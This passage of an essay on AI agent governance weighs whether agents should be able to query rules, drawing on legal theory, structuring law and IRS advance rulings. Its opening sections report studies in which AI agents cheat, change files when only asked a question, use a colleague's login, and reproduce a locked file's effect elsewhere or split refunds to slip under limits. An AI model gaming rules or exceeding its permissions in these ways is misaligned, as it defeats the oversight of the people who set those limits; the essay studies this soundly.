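The useful figure for a governor deciding whether to answer questions is how much a model's behaviour changes when it learns the rule. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest cheating rate of the 22 models in Kouremetis and colleagues' study, but it never cheated under the detailed rule. A governor who denied answers to the models that cheated most without a rule would therefore deny them to the model that improved most when given one. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less without a rule but didn't respond to either rule, so answers would presumably do little for it.

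Any single policy on asking will therefore be wrong for some agents. The condition (1 − *p*)*b* > *ph* means that answering is worthwhile only if the share *p* of agents that exploit the answers is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If, again with invented figures, an answer saves $5 when an agent uses it properly and costs $95 when an agent exploits it, the threshold is 5%. If *p* resembled the rates for the locked file with a written rule, a company should answer GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro but not Kimi K3. Refusing to answer all three would deprive the first two of information that had cut their violations from about 90% to zero, while the company would lose money on Kimi K3 if it answered every model.

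A company that runs its own agents can act on this because it knows which model each one uses, whereas a service that accepts agents from outsiders may not. The company would still need to test its own set-up. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one framework and 18.9% in another. Lim and Neo's three models each did worst in a different scenario. For example, Kimi K3 was the most likely to change files when the user had only asked a question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login. Results also go out of date quickly, as the difference between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon suggests.

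### What nobody has measured

No published experiment seems to have tested whether being able to query a rule makes agents more likely to evade it. A test would need two groups of agents with the same tasks, rule and enforcement, only one of which could query the rule. Lim and Neo varied whether agents had the rule, not whether they could query it. Zhang, Li and colleagues let every agent query the rule and compared those that did with those that didn't.

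Answers about the rules might prevent the misreadings that seem to account for most violations in these experiments. But they might also replace an agent's vague sense that something is off limits with a precise list of what is allowed, and an agent under pressure to finish could try each option on the list.

Most existing measures would miss that second effect because they count agents that break a stated rule or exceed what the user asked for. An agent with access to a policy checker can follow every written rule, get a "yes" for each step and still pay the customer $350 twice. To detect this, an experiment would need tasks with a known gap in the written rules and a judge who applies the intended rule. The agents that left the locked file untouched but reproduced its effect elsewhere suggest that some models would use such a gap if they saw one. It is still unknown whether being able to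 query the rules would help them find more gaps.

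## Clear law and the search for loopholes

Legislators faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, because a clear law helps people who look for loopholes as well as honest people. Some legal writers still want laws to be as clear as possible, while others would leave their limits vague. Legislatures have also found a way to state a limit precisely and still punish people who plan around it.

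### The case for law that people can know

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of a king called Rex, who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. At one point Rex writes a code and decides cases by it, but keeps it secret. His subjects resent this, because they can't follow rules they have never seen. A later code is public but so obscure that even lawyers can't understand it. Fuller thinks a ruler whose laws are entirely secret or unintelligible has failed to make law at all, rather than made bad law, since nobody can have a duty to obey a rule that the ruler hides from them. He also requires officials to apply the rules they have announced.

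Fuller thought a law could be clear without precise numbers, and that a plain appeal to common sense could guide people better than a rule that only looked exact.

American courts enforce part of this idea through the doctrine of fair notice. If a criminal statute is so vague that an average person has to guess at its meaning, a court can declare it void. The Heritage Foundation's *The Injustice of Imposing Domestic Criminal Liability* contrasts the doctrine with the Roman emperor Caligula, who published his laws where nobody could read them. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's vagrancy law that covered, among others, people who strolled around without a lawful purpose. The police had used it to arrest four people on their way to a nightclub for "prowling by auto". The Court objected that the law gave citizens no warning and let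 the police arrest almost anyone.

But the doctrine tolerates a good deal of vagueness. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Court upheld a regulation that told drivers carrying dangerous goods to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The Court thought it fair that someone who deliberately comes very close to breaking a rule should bear the risk of breaking it.

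Courts also don't usually require that a person knew the law. In a rare exception, *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who hadn't known that Los Angeles required convicted felons to register with the police. But *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law* (Singer, 1986) describes a man named Reyes who lost a similar case soon afterwards. Reyes had a fourteen-year-old marijuana conviction, and a law passed since then required him to register when he crossed the border. He took a short trip to Mexico without registering, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. Fair notice therefore mostly guarantees that people can find out what the law is, even if no one tells them.

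### The bad man and the blurred edge

Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), advised law students to look at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he wants to know what the courts will do. To him, a legal duty is only a prediction that someone who does a certain thing will suffer for it, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount.

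Holmes denied that this was cynical. He thought the practice of law tended to make people better, and he recommended the bad man's view only as a way to study law. He also pointed out that a bad man has as much reason as a good one to avoid trouble with the courts. If the law covers everything it should, telling the bad man exactly what it forbids will make him behave. The difficulty comes from acts that the law should cover but doesn't.

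*Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse* (Kahan, 1997) uses this difficulty to argue for obscurity in the law. It assumes that criminal law rests on a community's morality and that courts may judge people by their character as well as their acts. It also assumes that no set of written rules can capture all of that morality, so some immoral acts will always remain legal. If a law bans shotguns with barrels shorter than 17.5 inches, for example, people will cut theirs down to 18. Making the exact terms of the law easier to learn also makes such acts easier to find.

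Kahan adds that most people never need to look up the exact terms of the criminal law, because they comply with it just by behaving decently. Leaving its limits unclear therefore does them little harm, while making it risky for bad people to plan around it. Refusing to excuse mistakes about the law adds to the risk. Someone who thinks they have found a loophole will go to prison if they have misread the law, so the only safe course is to do what is right.

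The argument has an exception for duties that exist only because a legislature created them, since a good person can get these wrong. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending lectures by tax protesters. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that an honest belief that wages weren't taxable would be a defence, however unreasonable the belief was. Kahan thinks that Cheek probably didn't deserve this defence (a jury convicted him again at his retrial), but that the ruling protects many honest people who misunderstand a complicated tax code. In his view, ignorance of the law is an excuse when a virtuous person could have made the same mistake.

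His main example of courts penalising people who read the law closely is Julio Marrero, a federal prison guard arrested in a Manhattan disco for carrying a pistol without a licence. New York exempted guards at "any penal correctional institution". Marrero, his criminal justice instructor and local gun dealers all took this to include federal prisons, as did three of the six judges who first considered the question. New York's highest court still refused to let him plead a reasonable mistake, because it feared "game playing". If courts simply wanted people to learn the law, they would have rewarded Marrero for reading it.

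Kahan also mentions that Marrero's prison forbade its guards to carry guns and that Marrero had given guns to two companions. These facts make him less sympathetic, but the court didn't mention them, and its ruling would apply equally to a guard who had broken no prison rule and given no one a gun.

### What obscurity costs

Kahan supports the claim about deterrence with a calculation that uses invented numbers. A person would gain 40 from an act. Looking for a version of it that seems legal costs 5 and succeeds half the time. Even then, there is a 20% chance that the act is illegal after all, with a penalty of 100. If courts excuse reasonable mistakes, the search is worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15. If they don't, Kahan subtracts another 0.2 × 100 = 20 and gets −5, which makes the person worse off for searching.

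This calculation contains a slip. The person risks the penalty only after finding something and acting on it, which happens half the time, so the value is

0.5 × (40 − 0.2 × 100) − 5 = 5.

The search is still worthwhile, though the gain is only a third of what it was before. The penalty would have to exceed 150 to deter this person. Obscurity discourages the search for loopholes, as Kahan argues, but it doesn't stop the search on these figures.

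A more serious problem is that Kahan uses the same figures elsewhere in the essay for someone who researches whether a planned act is legal. Refusing to excuse mistakes reduces the value of that research by the same amount. The policy therefore discourages anyone who wants to know what the law allows, whatever their reason.

Kahan accepts that some people will also give up acts that are barely legal, and he welcomes this because he thinks such acts are usually immoral. That may be true of selling a drug designed to differ slightly from a banned one. It is much less convincing for ephedrine, an asthma medicine that pharmacies in some states sold without a prescription while Idaho treated it as a controlled substance. Idaho's courts refused to accept ignorance as a defence, even though a buyer would have had no moral reason to suspect that the drug was restricted. Minnesota's legislature once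 voted to ban the stimulant phentermine without realizing that it had already been illegal there for more than a year.

Modern criminal law is so extensive that such surprises are likely. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counts thousands of criminal offences in federal statutes and hundreds of thousands in federal regulations. Nobody can know them all, and many are acts that aren't wrong in themselves.

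Vague laws also give officials power, as the Jacksonville case showed. If the text doesn't settle who has broken the law, police and prosecutors decide, and they may mistake an unpopular person for a bad one. Kahan shares some of this worry. He defends moral judgment in criminal law but wants judges to make it openly so that the public can criticize it.

Kahan offers cases, but no measurements, to show that obscurity reduces wrongdoing. The psychological study *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense* (2007) supports his view that people judge a mistake partly by the morality of the act. But that is evidence about whom people want to excuse, and it leaves open whether uncertainty prevents crime.

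Even if the argument is right, it may not apply to most of the rules that governed agents ask about. A $500 limit on refunds is more like a tax rule than a law against assault, since an agent couldn't work out the number from good character alone. The argument works better for a ban on deceiving customers, because an agent that asks exactly how misleading a statement may be has probably misunderstood what the governor wants.

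### Deciding before or after the act

The choice between clear and vague law is partly a choice about when to decide what the law requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a law a rule if legislators decide its content before people act, and a standard if a judge or other official decides it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

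A rule, such as a speed limit, usually costs more to create than a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, because somebody has to investigate which speeds are dangerous. A standard costs more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will consider excessive, and the court has to work it out in each case. If writing the rule costs an extra *R* and each use of the standard costs an extra *s*, the rule is cheaper once people have used it more than *R*/*s* times. With invented figures of $10,000 and $5, that is 2,000 uses. This favours rules for refunds, which a company may pay thousands of times a month, and standards for situations too unusual to justify working out the answer in advance.

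Kaplow also argues that people's behaviour usually follows rules more closely than standards. If it is easy to find out how a law applies, more people will do so and act accordingly. A standard may describe the right behaviour more accurately but have less effect, because people can't tell what it requires before they act.

This distinction differs from the one between simple and complicated laws, though the two are easy to confuse. A speed limit could vary with the weather, the traffic and the type of vehicle and still be a rule, if legislators settled it all in advance. Kaplow therefore warns against blaming all rules for the bad fit of simple ones. A more detailed rule can fit better, although it takes more effort to write and to look up.

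Legislators write rules before people act, so they can close only the loopholes they foresee, while a judge who applies a standard afterwards knows exactly what the person did. An advance answer removes some of the judge's advantage. If an official tells a driver that 60 is not excessive on a certain road, the standard becomes a rule for that driver, who can then plan around it.

### One message for the public, another for judges

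A governor might try to deter people with a strict public rule while treating them fairly under a private one. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) explores how this could work. Conduct rules tell the public how to behave, and decision rules tell officials how to treat people who have misbehaved. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, where each group hears only its own rules, and calls this acoustic separation.

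Telling the public and judges different rules would resolve an old dispute about duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. If courts accept the defence, some people may give in to threats too easily, but if courts reject it, they punish people for yielding to pressure that the judges might not have withstood either. If the public and judges were in separate soundproof rooms, the public would hear only that the act is a crime, while judges would hear that they should acquit anyone who acted under duress.

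Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems achieve part of this separation, though he says pointing it out doesn't mean he approves. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might do this with ignorance of the law. They could declare plainly that ignorance is no excuse, then excuse the defendant in technical language that few non-lawyers would understand.

The arrangement fails once people can ask about it. Suppose someone who has received a threat asks an official whether a court would punish them for giving in. The official can answer truthfully and reveal the judges' rule, or lie to the person who asked. The official could also decline to answer, but if officials declined only when judges had a hidden exception, the refusal would reveal the exception. To keep exceptions hidden, officials would have to turn away every question about what the courts will do, including those from people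 who just want to comply.

Verdicts can reveal the hidden rule too. Dan-Cohen concedes that even in the imaginary world, people might work out the judges' instructions from the pattern of outcomes. Singer objects that a real court breaks the separation as soon as it publishes an opinion announcing an exception.

The two also disagree about prisoners who escape because another inmate has threatened to rape or kill them. Some courts have imposed strict conditions on their defence. Dan-Cohen explains this by saying that prisoners follow legal news closely, so a generous rule would soon change their behaviour. Singer replies that courts had been relaxing their approach for fifteen years, and that they mainly feared prisoners would invent threats. Singer seems to explain the trend better. But a prisoner who knows the defence exists can more easily invent a threat that fits it, so the two explanations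 are closer than Singer suggests.

Dan-Cohen's main example is easier to justify because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, and nobody complains about escaping a punishment they expected. A governor worried about loopholes would want a hidden rule that is stricter than the public one. It would tell agents that all refunds below $500 are fine and privately instruct its reviewers to penalize some of them. That would punish agents for relying on what the governor told them, and it would violate Fuller's requirement that officials apply the rules they have announced.

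### A clear limit and a ban on evading it

Legislatures can avoid this unfairness by publishing both the exact limit and a broader rule against getting around it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to find laundered money. Customers could avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, several appeals courts didn't consider this a crime, so Congress made it one in 1986.

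The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Congress did not change the $10,000 reporting threshold, and anyone can still ask a bank about it. A shop can legally deposit $9,500 if that is what it took that week, but choosing that amount to prevent a report is a crime.

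The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) recounts how Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack, came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but that a cashier's cheque (one drawn on a bank's own funds) would not trigger a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, each from a different bank.

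Everyone agreed that Ratzlaf had meant to avoid the reports, but they disagreed over whether he also had to know that avoiding them was illegal. The statute at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this word required him to know. It reasoned that splitting cash isn't obviously wicked. A business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and someone else might split cash for fear that a report would attract burglars.

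The U.S. Supreme Court also recalled that in 1862, Congress put a two-cent tax on cheques for $20 or more. A person who owed $20 could legally avoid the tax by writing two $10 cheques.

Congress disagreed in the case of cash, and removed the word "willfully" from the offence within nine months. In the House debate on an earlier version of the change, one of the bill's sponsors explained that prosecutors should have to prove only that defendants intended to evade the reports, not that they knew structuring was a crime (Congressional Record, *General Leave*, 1994). The U.S. Department of Justice describes the law the same way for offences completed after 23 September 1994. The department had had to drop many pending cases because its agents hadn't collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the ban.

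A person must still know about a reporting requirement to intend to evade it, so a customer who deposits $9,500 without having heard of the requirement is innocent. If a customer asks the cashier about the reporting threshold, learns that it is $10,000 and then deposits $9,500, the conversation helps the prosecution by ruling out ignorance, though it doesn't prove intent to evade.

The current law still has a problem with fair notice. The U.S. Supreme Court mentions that the Treasury proposed in 1988 to make banks tell customers about the ban on structuring, but dropped the idea in 1989. A customer may therefore hear about the $10,000 threshold but not the ban, and go to prison for splitting up transactions to stay under it. A governor could avoid this by stating the threshold and the ban in the same answer.

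The split refund is a close parallel. A company could keep its $500 limit and also forbid agents from splitting a payment to avoid approval. Unlike a daily cap, this ban would not affect separate payments for unrelated orders.

Enforcing such a ban is harder than enforcing the limit because a policy checker can't detect why the agent chose to pay $350. Someone has to infer the purpose from the records, such as a refused request for $700 followed a minute later by two smaller ones. The checker could hold obvious cases for review, but a person would have to judge many of the others after the customer had received the money.

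A ban based on purpose also catches innocent people. A business owner who makes two deposits a week to avoid an audit may owe no tax and have nothing to hide. The government admitted to the U.S. Supreme Court that it could prosecute her under its reading of the law, and Congress then adopted essentially that reading.

### Rules against avoidance in general

The structuring offence protects a single limit. Tax law has thousands of provisions that people might exploit, and courts and legislatures have given tax authorities broader protection.

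In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a plan by Evelyn Gregory, who owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Tax law made an exception for company reorganizations, so she used a plan in which every step met the written definition of one. She created a new company in September 1928, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it six days after its creation. She received the shares and sold them for about $133,000.

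The Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. But it decided that Gregory had not done "the thing which the statute intended", because the new company had no business purpose and existed only to pass on the shares. In effect, the Court applied the intended rule instead of the written one, and Gregory could not have learned from any published provision that it would.

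Britain has since written such a principle into legislation. The general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013 applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. Such an arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The factors to consider include whether it involves contrived steps or exploits a shortcoming in the law. The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers, because an arrangement isn't abusive if sensible people could disagree about whether it was acceptable.

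The Act also limits what officials can do with the rule. The tax authority has to prove that an arrangement is abusive, and it must first seek the opinion of an independent panel. This partly answers the objection that vague law gives officials too much power. The tradeoff is that the rule catches only fairly extreme schemes and misses many clever ones.

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan doubted that broad standards of this kind could stay broad. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they studied creative compliance, their term for following the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. British companies, for example, borrowed money through firms that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. The debts didn't appear in the group's accounts, so investors thought the group was safer than it was.

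Regulators responded by widening the definitions and requiring accounts to reflect the substance of a transaction, whatever its legal form. McBarnet and Whelan expected businesses to press for certainty about what this meant, and regulators to issue guidance and more specific tests. Companies could then design their transactions around those tests, as they had with the old definitions.

The same could happen to a company that told its agents not to split refunds to avoid approval. Agents would ask how far apart two payments to the same customer have to be. If the company answered that seven days was enough, an agent could pay half the money now and the other half in a week.

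## How public authorities answer before the act

For decades, tax authorities have answered questions about planned transactions from people who want to pay the right amount and from people who want to pay as little as possible. An advance ruling is an official answer on how the law applies to a transaction that the taxpayer describes but has not yet carried out or reported. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) cites surveys of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Advance rulings were available in 13 of the 20 members surveyed in 1988 and in 28 of 30 by 2005.

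### What a taxpayer has to hand over

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls its advance rulings private letter rulings. It updates the procedure for them every year, and its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) sets out the 2026 version, Revenue Procedure 2026-1.

Suppose a company plans to split into two businesses and requests a ruling on whether its shareholders will owe tax on the new shares. The request must identify the interested parties, describe the whole transaction and the business reasons for it, and include copies of the contracts. An officer who knows the facts personally must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant ones. The company's lawyer can't sign this declaration, and neither can an officer whose only job is to obtain the ruling.

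For an honest company, requesting an advance ruling from the IRS is mostly paperwork. The IRS's *1545-1522 Supporting Statement* estimates an average of 80 hours per applicant. Someone probing the rules has a bigger problem, because the facts in the request must be true. An AI agent could ask a refund checker about made-up customers, but a taxpayer who did the equivalent would be committing perjury.

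The IRS also refuses to rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, so the company can't submit three versions of the split and pick whichever one passes. In its request, the company must disclose earlier requests on the same or a similar issue, including any that it, a related party or their representatives withdrew. A company that spread its questions across several subsidiaries would have to reveal this.

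The IRS also will not ordinarily rule on only part of an integrated transaction. This guards against plans that look acceptable only when each step is judged separately, like Evelyn Gregory's reorganization or the two refunds of $350. There are exceptions, however. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Will Restart ‘Significant-Issue’ Letter Rulings on Spin-Offs* (2026) reports that in May the IRS resumed ruling on single "significant issues" within some corporate deals. Such a ruling may be all an honest company needs, but the IRS has not approved the rest of the deal.

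### What it costs to ask

The standard fee for a private letter ruling in 2026 is $43,700, according to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1*. Taxpayers with gross income below $400,000 pay $3,450, and those with at least $400,000 but less than $10 million pay $9,775. Advisers often charge more than the IRS. Gardner, Polk and Yazzie, in *Private Letter Rulings*, say from their own experience that advisers' fees can exceed $100,000, and sometimes $1 million.

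Ten questions are enough to find a hidden refund limit. Even if the IRS were willing to answer such a series, the questions would cost $437,000 at the standard fee.

But a fee selects askers by how much an answer is worth to them, whatever their reason for asking. A corporation looking for a loophole worth $50 million will pay $43,700, while a charity with an honest question may not. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, notes that the fee for some exempt organizations rose from $10,000 to $28,300 in 2015.

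### Learning the answer and withdrawing

An IRS official contacts the company within 21 days of the ruling request reaching the right office. When possible, the official says what ruling they will recommend. If the answer looks unfavourable, the official also says whether minor changes would help, which lets the company correct a technical defect. The official won't suggest precise changes that would materially alter the transaction.

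If the IRS still intends to rule against the company, it tells the company so orally and gives it ten days to withdraw its request. The company can then learn that the answer is no without receiving an adverse ruling.

When a company withdraws its request, the IRS keeps the papers and generally notifies the officials who would audit the company, sometimes adding its view of the issue. It generally doesn't notify them if the company states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction, so a company that accepts the answer attracts little further attention. A company that withdraws and goes ahead anyway will generally have alerted its auditors, which makes withdrawal less useful for probing the rules.

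Some taxpayers let the IRS issue an adverse ruling anyway. TaxProf Blog (2024) describes a study by Marks of 461 such rulings, which in theory shouldn't exist. Some of these taxpayers may want a written refusal, for example to show a business partner that a proposed deal won't work.

### What the answer protects

A favourable letter ruling protects the taxpayer who relies on it, unlike a yes from Raghav and colleagues' pre-flight check. The taxpayer attaches the ruling to their tax return, and the auditor ordinarily has to apply it after checking that the stated facts were accurate, that the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed, and that the law hasn't changed.

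The IRS revokes a ruling retroactively if the company that requested it misstated or omitted a controlling fact. If the IRS simply changes its mind, it generally doesn't apply the change to past transactions, provided that the company obtained the ruling in advance and relied on it in good faith. Companies have a reason to disclose everything, since a ruling obtained by leaving out an awkward fact gives little protection. A ruling also covers only one transaction, so the company can't reuse it for a similar deal.

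The IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed. Other taxpayers may not rely on them as precedent, but TaxProf Blog notes that advisers follow them closely and plan their clients' affairs around them. Someone looking for a loophole can therefore read for free the answers that others paid for. But publication also lets outsiders see whether the IRS treats similar taxpayers alike, and lets Congress see which gaps the rulings have exposed.

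### Questions the IRS won't answer

A companion document, Revenue Procedure 2026-3, lists topics on which the IRS won't rule or ordinarily won't rule, many because they depend too heavily on the facts of each case. Taxpayers can check the list before they spend money on a request. Because the list applies to everyone, taxpayers can't infer anything about their own chances from a refusal based on it. Selective refusals, by contrast, would expose Dan-Cohen's hidden exceptions.

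The IRS can also decline questions that aren't on the list, for example because it lacks staff. When it does, it commits to treating everyone who asks the same question consistently.

Some of the excluded topics have been the ones where rulings would most help people plan around the law. According to Gardner and colleagues, in 2003 the IRS stopped ruling on whether certain tax-free deals had a genuine business purpose and whether they were devices for paying out profits without the tax on dividends. Both tests exist to catch avoidance, and a series of rulings would have shown planners how little was enough to pass. It would also have helped companies with genuine reasons for their deals. The policy has changed several times since, and in 2024 the IRS removed several corporate reorganization issues from the list of excluded topics.

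Refusing to answer can also stop deals that may be legal. In 2015, the IRS declined to rule on Yahoo's plan to spin off its 384 million shares in Alibaba. Yahoo would have faced a tax bill of about $7 billion if the transaction turned out to be taxable, so it held off and later used a modified plan. Even an unfavourable ruling doesn't always stop a deal. Gardner and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Hayn of acquisitions that were meant to be tax-free. Every company that received a favourable ruling completed its deal, and so did some, but fewer than half, of those that received an unfavourable one.

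### Why few taxpayers ask

Gardner and colleagues put the number of letter rulings issued in 2023 at more than 2,000. The IRS data book counts letter rulings only as part of a broader category, "guidance and assistance", in which the agency closed 4,741 cases in fiscal 2025. Both figures are tiny compared with the more than 150 million income tax returns that individuals file each year.

Givati argues that the cost of applying can't fully explain this, and that taxpayers also have strategic reasons not to ask. The IRS audited only about 1% of returns when he wrote, but an official will certainly look at a transaction if the taxpayer requests a ruling on it. Even a large company that expects an audit every year can hope that the auditor will miss a doubtful item, and requesting a ruling would reveal it.

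Taxpayers may also prefer a less expert official. Specialists at the national office issue rulings, while local agents do the audits and make more mistakes. Taxpayers can appeal a mistake that raises their tax bill and keep quiet about one that lowers it.

Publication makes the IRS more cautious too. A generous ruling may lead many other taxpayers to expect the same treatment, whereas a generous decision in an audit stays private. Once a taxpayer has completed a transaction, it can no longer avoid the tax by cancelling, so it has a strong reason to fight an adverse decision, and the IRS may give in if it doesn't want to go to court.

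Suppose, with invented figures, that a doubtful reading of the law would save a taxpayer $100,000, and that the IRS would reject that reading half the time if it looked. Asking for a ruling leaves an expected saving of $50,000, before any fee. If the taxpayer doesn't ask and there is a 5% chance that an auditor notices, the expected saving is

$100,000 − 0.05 × 0.5 × ($100,000 + *F*) = $97,500 − 0.025*F*,

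where *F* is the penalty for being wrong. Even if rulings were free, the penalty would have to exceed $1.9 million, 19 times the tax at stake, before asking became the better choice. Givati thinks that a taxpayer who adopts one of several possible readings faces no real risk of a penalty at all.

The calculation assumes that the taxpayer will go ahead regardless. A ruling is worth much more to someone who would cancel after an unfavorable one, as Yahoo might have done. Givati also describes cases in which taxpayers can pressure the IRS when they ask, by threatening to switch to an alternative that would bring in less tax. He still concludes that the disadvantages usually outweigh the advantages.

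Gardner and colleagues tested whether requesting a tax ruling attracts the authorities' attention, using 16,383 yearly observations of listed companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies set aside reserves for tax they may turn out to owe. If a reserve shrinks because of a settlement, an authority probably examined the issue, but if it shrinks because the time limit ran out, probably nobody did. By this measure, companies that had requested rulings faced more monitoring than others, although they showed no sign of taking more aggressive tax positions. Companies that relied on a private adviser's opinion faced no extra monitoring.

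The evidence is indirect, because the study identified requests from companies' public filings, and companies that ask may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure. If the result holds, scrutiny deters companies that ask honestly as well as those probing the rules. A company with a doubtful plan can go to a private adviser instead, and then the IRS learns nothing about the plan in advance.

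The IRS could respond by charging less for rulings. Gardner and colleagues build on a model by Diller, Kortebusch, Schneider and Sureth-Sloane (2017) in which requests also benefit the tax authority, because the taxpayer sets out the facts and doubtful points that an auditor would otherwise have to find. An authority that considered this benefit when setting its fee would attract more requests.

### No-action letters and bribery opinions

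The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has a less formal procedure. A company describes a plan, and the SEC's staff may send back a no-action letter, stating that they would not recommend enforcement action if the company carried out the plan as described. These letters don't bind the commissioners, the courts or investors who might sue, but the staff rarely go back on them.

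The US Justice Department answers questions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies from bribing foreign officials. A senior officer must certify that the request is complete, and the department aims to reply within 30 days of receiving all the information. If it approves the conduct, a court will presume that the conduct was legal unless prosecutors prove otherwise.

| | IRS letter ruling | SEC no-action letter | Justice Department opinion |
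|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard fee** | $43,700 | None | None |
| **Hypothetical questions** | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| **Effect of a yes** | Protects the asker on the facts disclosed | Staff won't recommend enforcement | Creates a presumption that the conduct is legal |
| **Publication** | Without names | With names | Usually without names |

All three refuse hypothetical questions, which suggests that regulators consider this refusal one of the more important safeguards. The SEC can probably manage without a fee partly because it publishes the asker's name, and few companies would want their investors and competitors to read a series of their questions about the limits of securities law.

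An opinion from the Justice Department can be very valuable to an honest company in an emergency. One shipping company told the department that a foreign navy had detained one of its captains, who was seriously ill, and that an intermediary had demanded $175,000 for his release. In an opinion published in January 2022, the department said it wouldn't prosecute the company for paying, because it would be acting under duress and without a corrupt motive.

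Companies still rarely ask for opinions, and the department issued none between November 2014 and August 2020. Givati's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly here, because a company that asks is telling a prosecutor that it is considering a payment that might be a bribe. A company can withdraw its request, but the department may keep the documents and use them for other government purposes.

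### When an answer benefits everyone else

People value an answer if it helps them make a better decision for themselves, but that decision may not be better for others. Shavell (1988), in *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts*, analyses when it is better for both. He writes about advice from lawyers, but much the same reasoning applies to advice from officials.

In an invented example, an act would earn a company 40, but there is an even chance that the law forbids it. If it is forbidden, it would do 100 in harm and carry a penalty of the same amount. Without advice, the company doesn't act, because the expected penalty of 50 exceeds the gain. With advice, it acts if the act is legal, which is worth 20 to it on average. If legal acts harm nobody, society also gains 20, minus the cost of the advice.

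Now suppose that a share *g* of the legal acts fall in the gap and do 100 of harm without any penalty. Uncertainty had prevented these along with the harmless ones, and a yes allows both. The average value to society of each yes is then

40 − 100*g*,

which is negative if more than 40% of the permitted acts are harmful. The advice is still worth 20 to the company, so its willingness to pay reveals nothing about whether the answer is good for anyone else.

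Advice can also do harm when the law forbids an act but rarely punishes it. If a lawyer tells a client that the chance of getting caught is 10%, the client may commit an offence that a higher estimate would have prevented. A letter ruling avoids this problem because it covers how the law applies to a taxpayer's transaction, not how likely an audit is.

Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, show that people may also pay for more advice than is socially worthwhile. Under a negligence rule, a driver who is just careful enough owes nothing after an accident, while one who is slightly less careful may owe the full cost of the damage. Knowing the exact standard can therefore be worth a lot to the driver, even though the slight difference in care hardly changes the risk to others. This is an argument for charging for precise answers.

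### Luxembourg's generous answers

Restrictions on asking accomplish little if the authority readily approves the requests it receives. In November 2014, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Luxembourg tax rulings that the accounting firm PwC had obtained for more than 340 client companies, mostly between 2002 and 2010. Many of the approved arrangements moved profits through Luxembourg, and some companies paid less than 1% tax on the profits they sent there.

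PwC described its clients' plans to Luxembourg's tax authority, which agreed to them, so PwC didn't have to search for an unguarded gap by trial and error. Strictly speaking, the plans weren't in a gap, because Luxembourg had approved them. Luxembourg gained business from these arrangements, while much of the lost tax would have gone to other countries, whose governments couldn't see the rulings, so those that would have objected had no say.

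The European Union's main response was to have its members automatically exchange information about tax rulings that affect other countries, which they have done since 2017. The IRS now asks applicants who deal with related foreign companies whether the ruling they want concerns certain sensitive subjects, such as the prices that related companies charge each other, and it may share the ruling with treaty partners.

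Undoing generous answers has proved harder. The European Commission ordered Luxembourg to recover tax from Fiat, Amazon and Engie because it considered their advance tax rulings illegal subsidies. The EU's highest court decided against the Commission in all three cases.

### Automated answers

Few people would pay even the reduced fee of $3,450 for a letter ruling on whether they can deduct a dental bill. For such questions, the IRS offers a free online tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, which displays an answer after the user responds to a series of prompts. The tool, which Blank and Osofsky (2020) examine in *Automated Legal Guidance*, has almost none of the safeguards of a letter ruling. Users don't give their names, they can change their answers and try again as often as they like, and the result doesn't bind the IRS.

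Blank and Osofsky argue that such tools depend on "simplexity", their word for presenting complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple and clear. As a result, users may wrongly get a yes and later owe tax and perhaps a penalty, or wrongly get a no, pay too much and never find out. Wealthier taxpayers have advisers who know when the simple answer is wrong, so the errors fall mainly on people who can't afford advisers.

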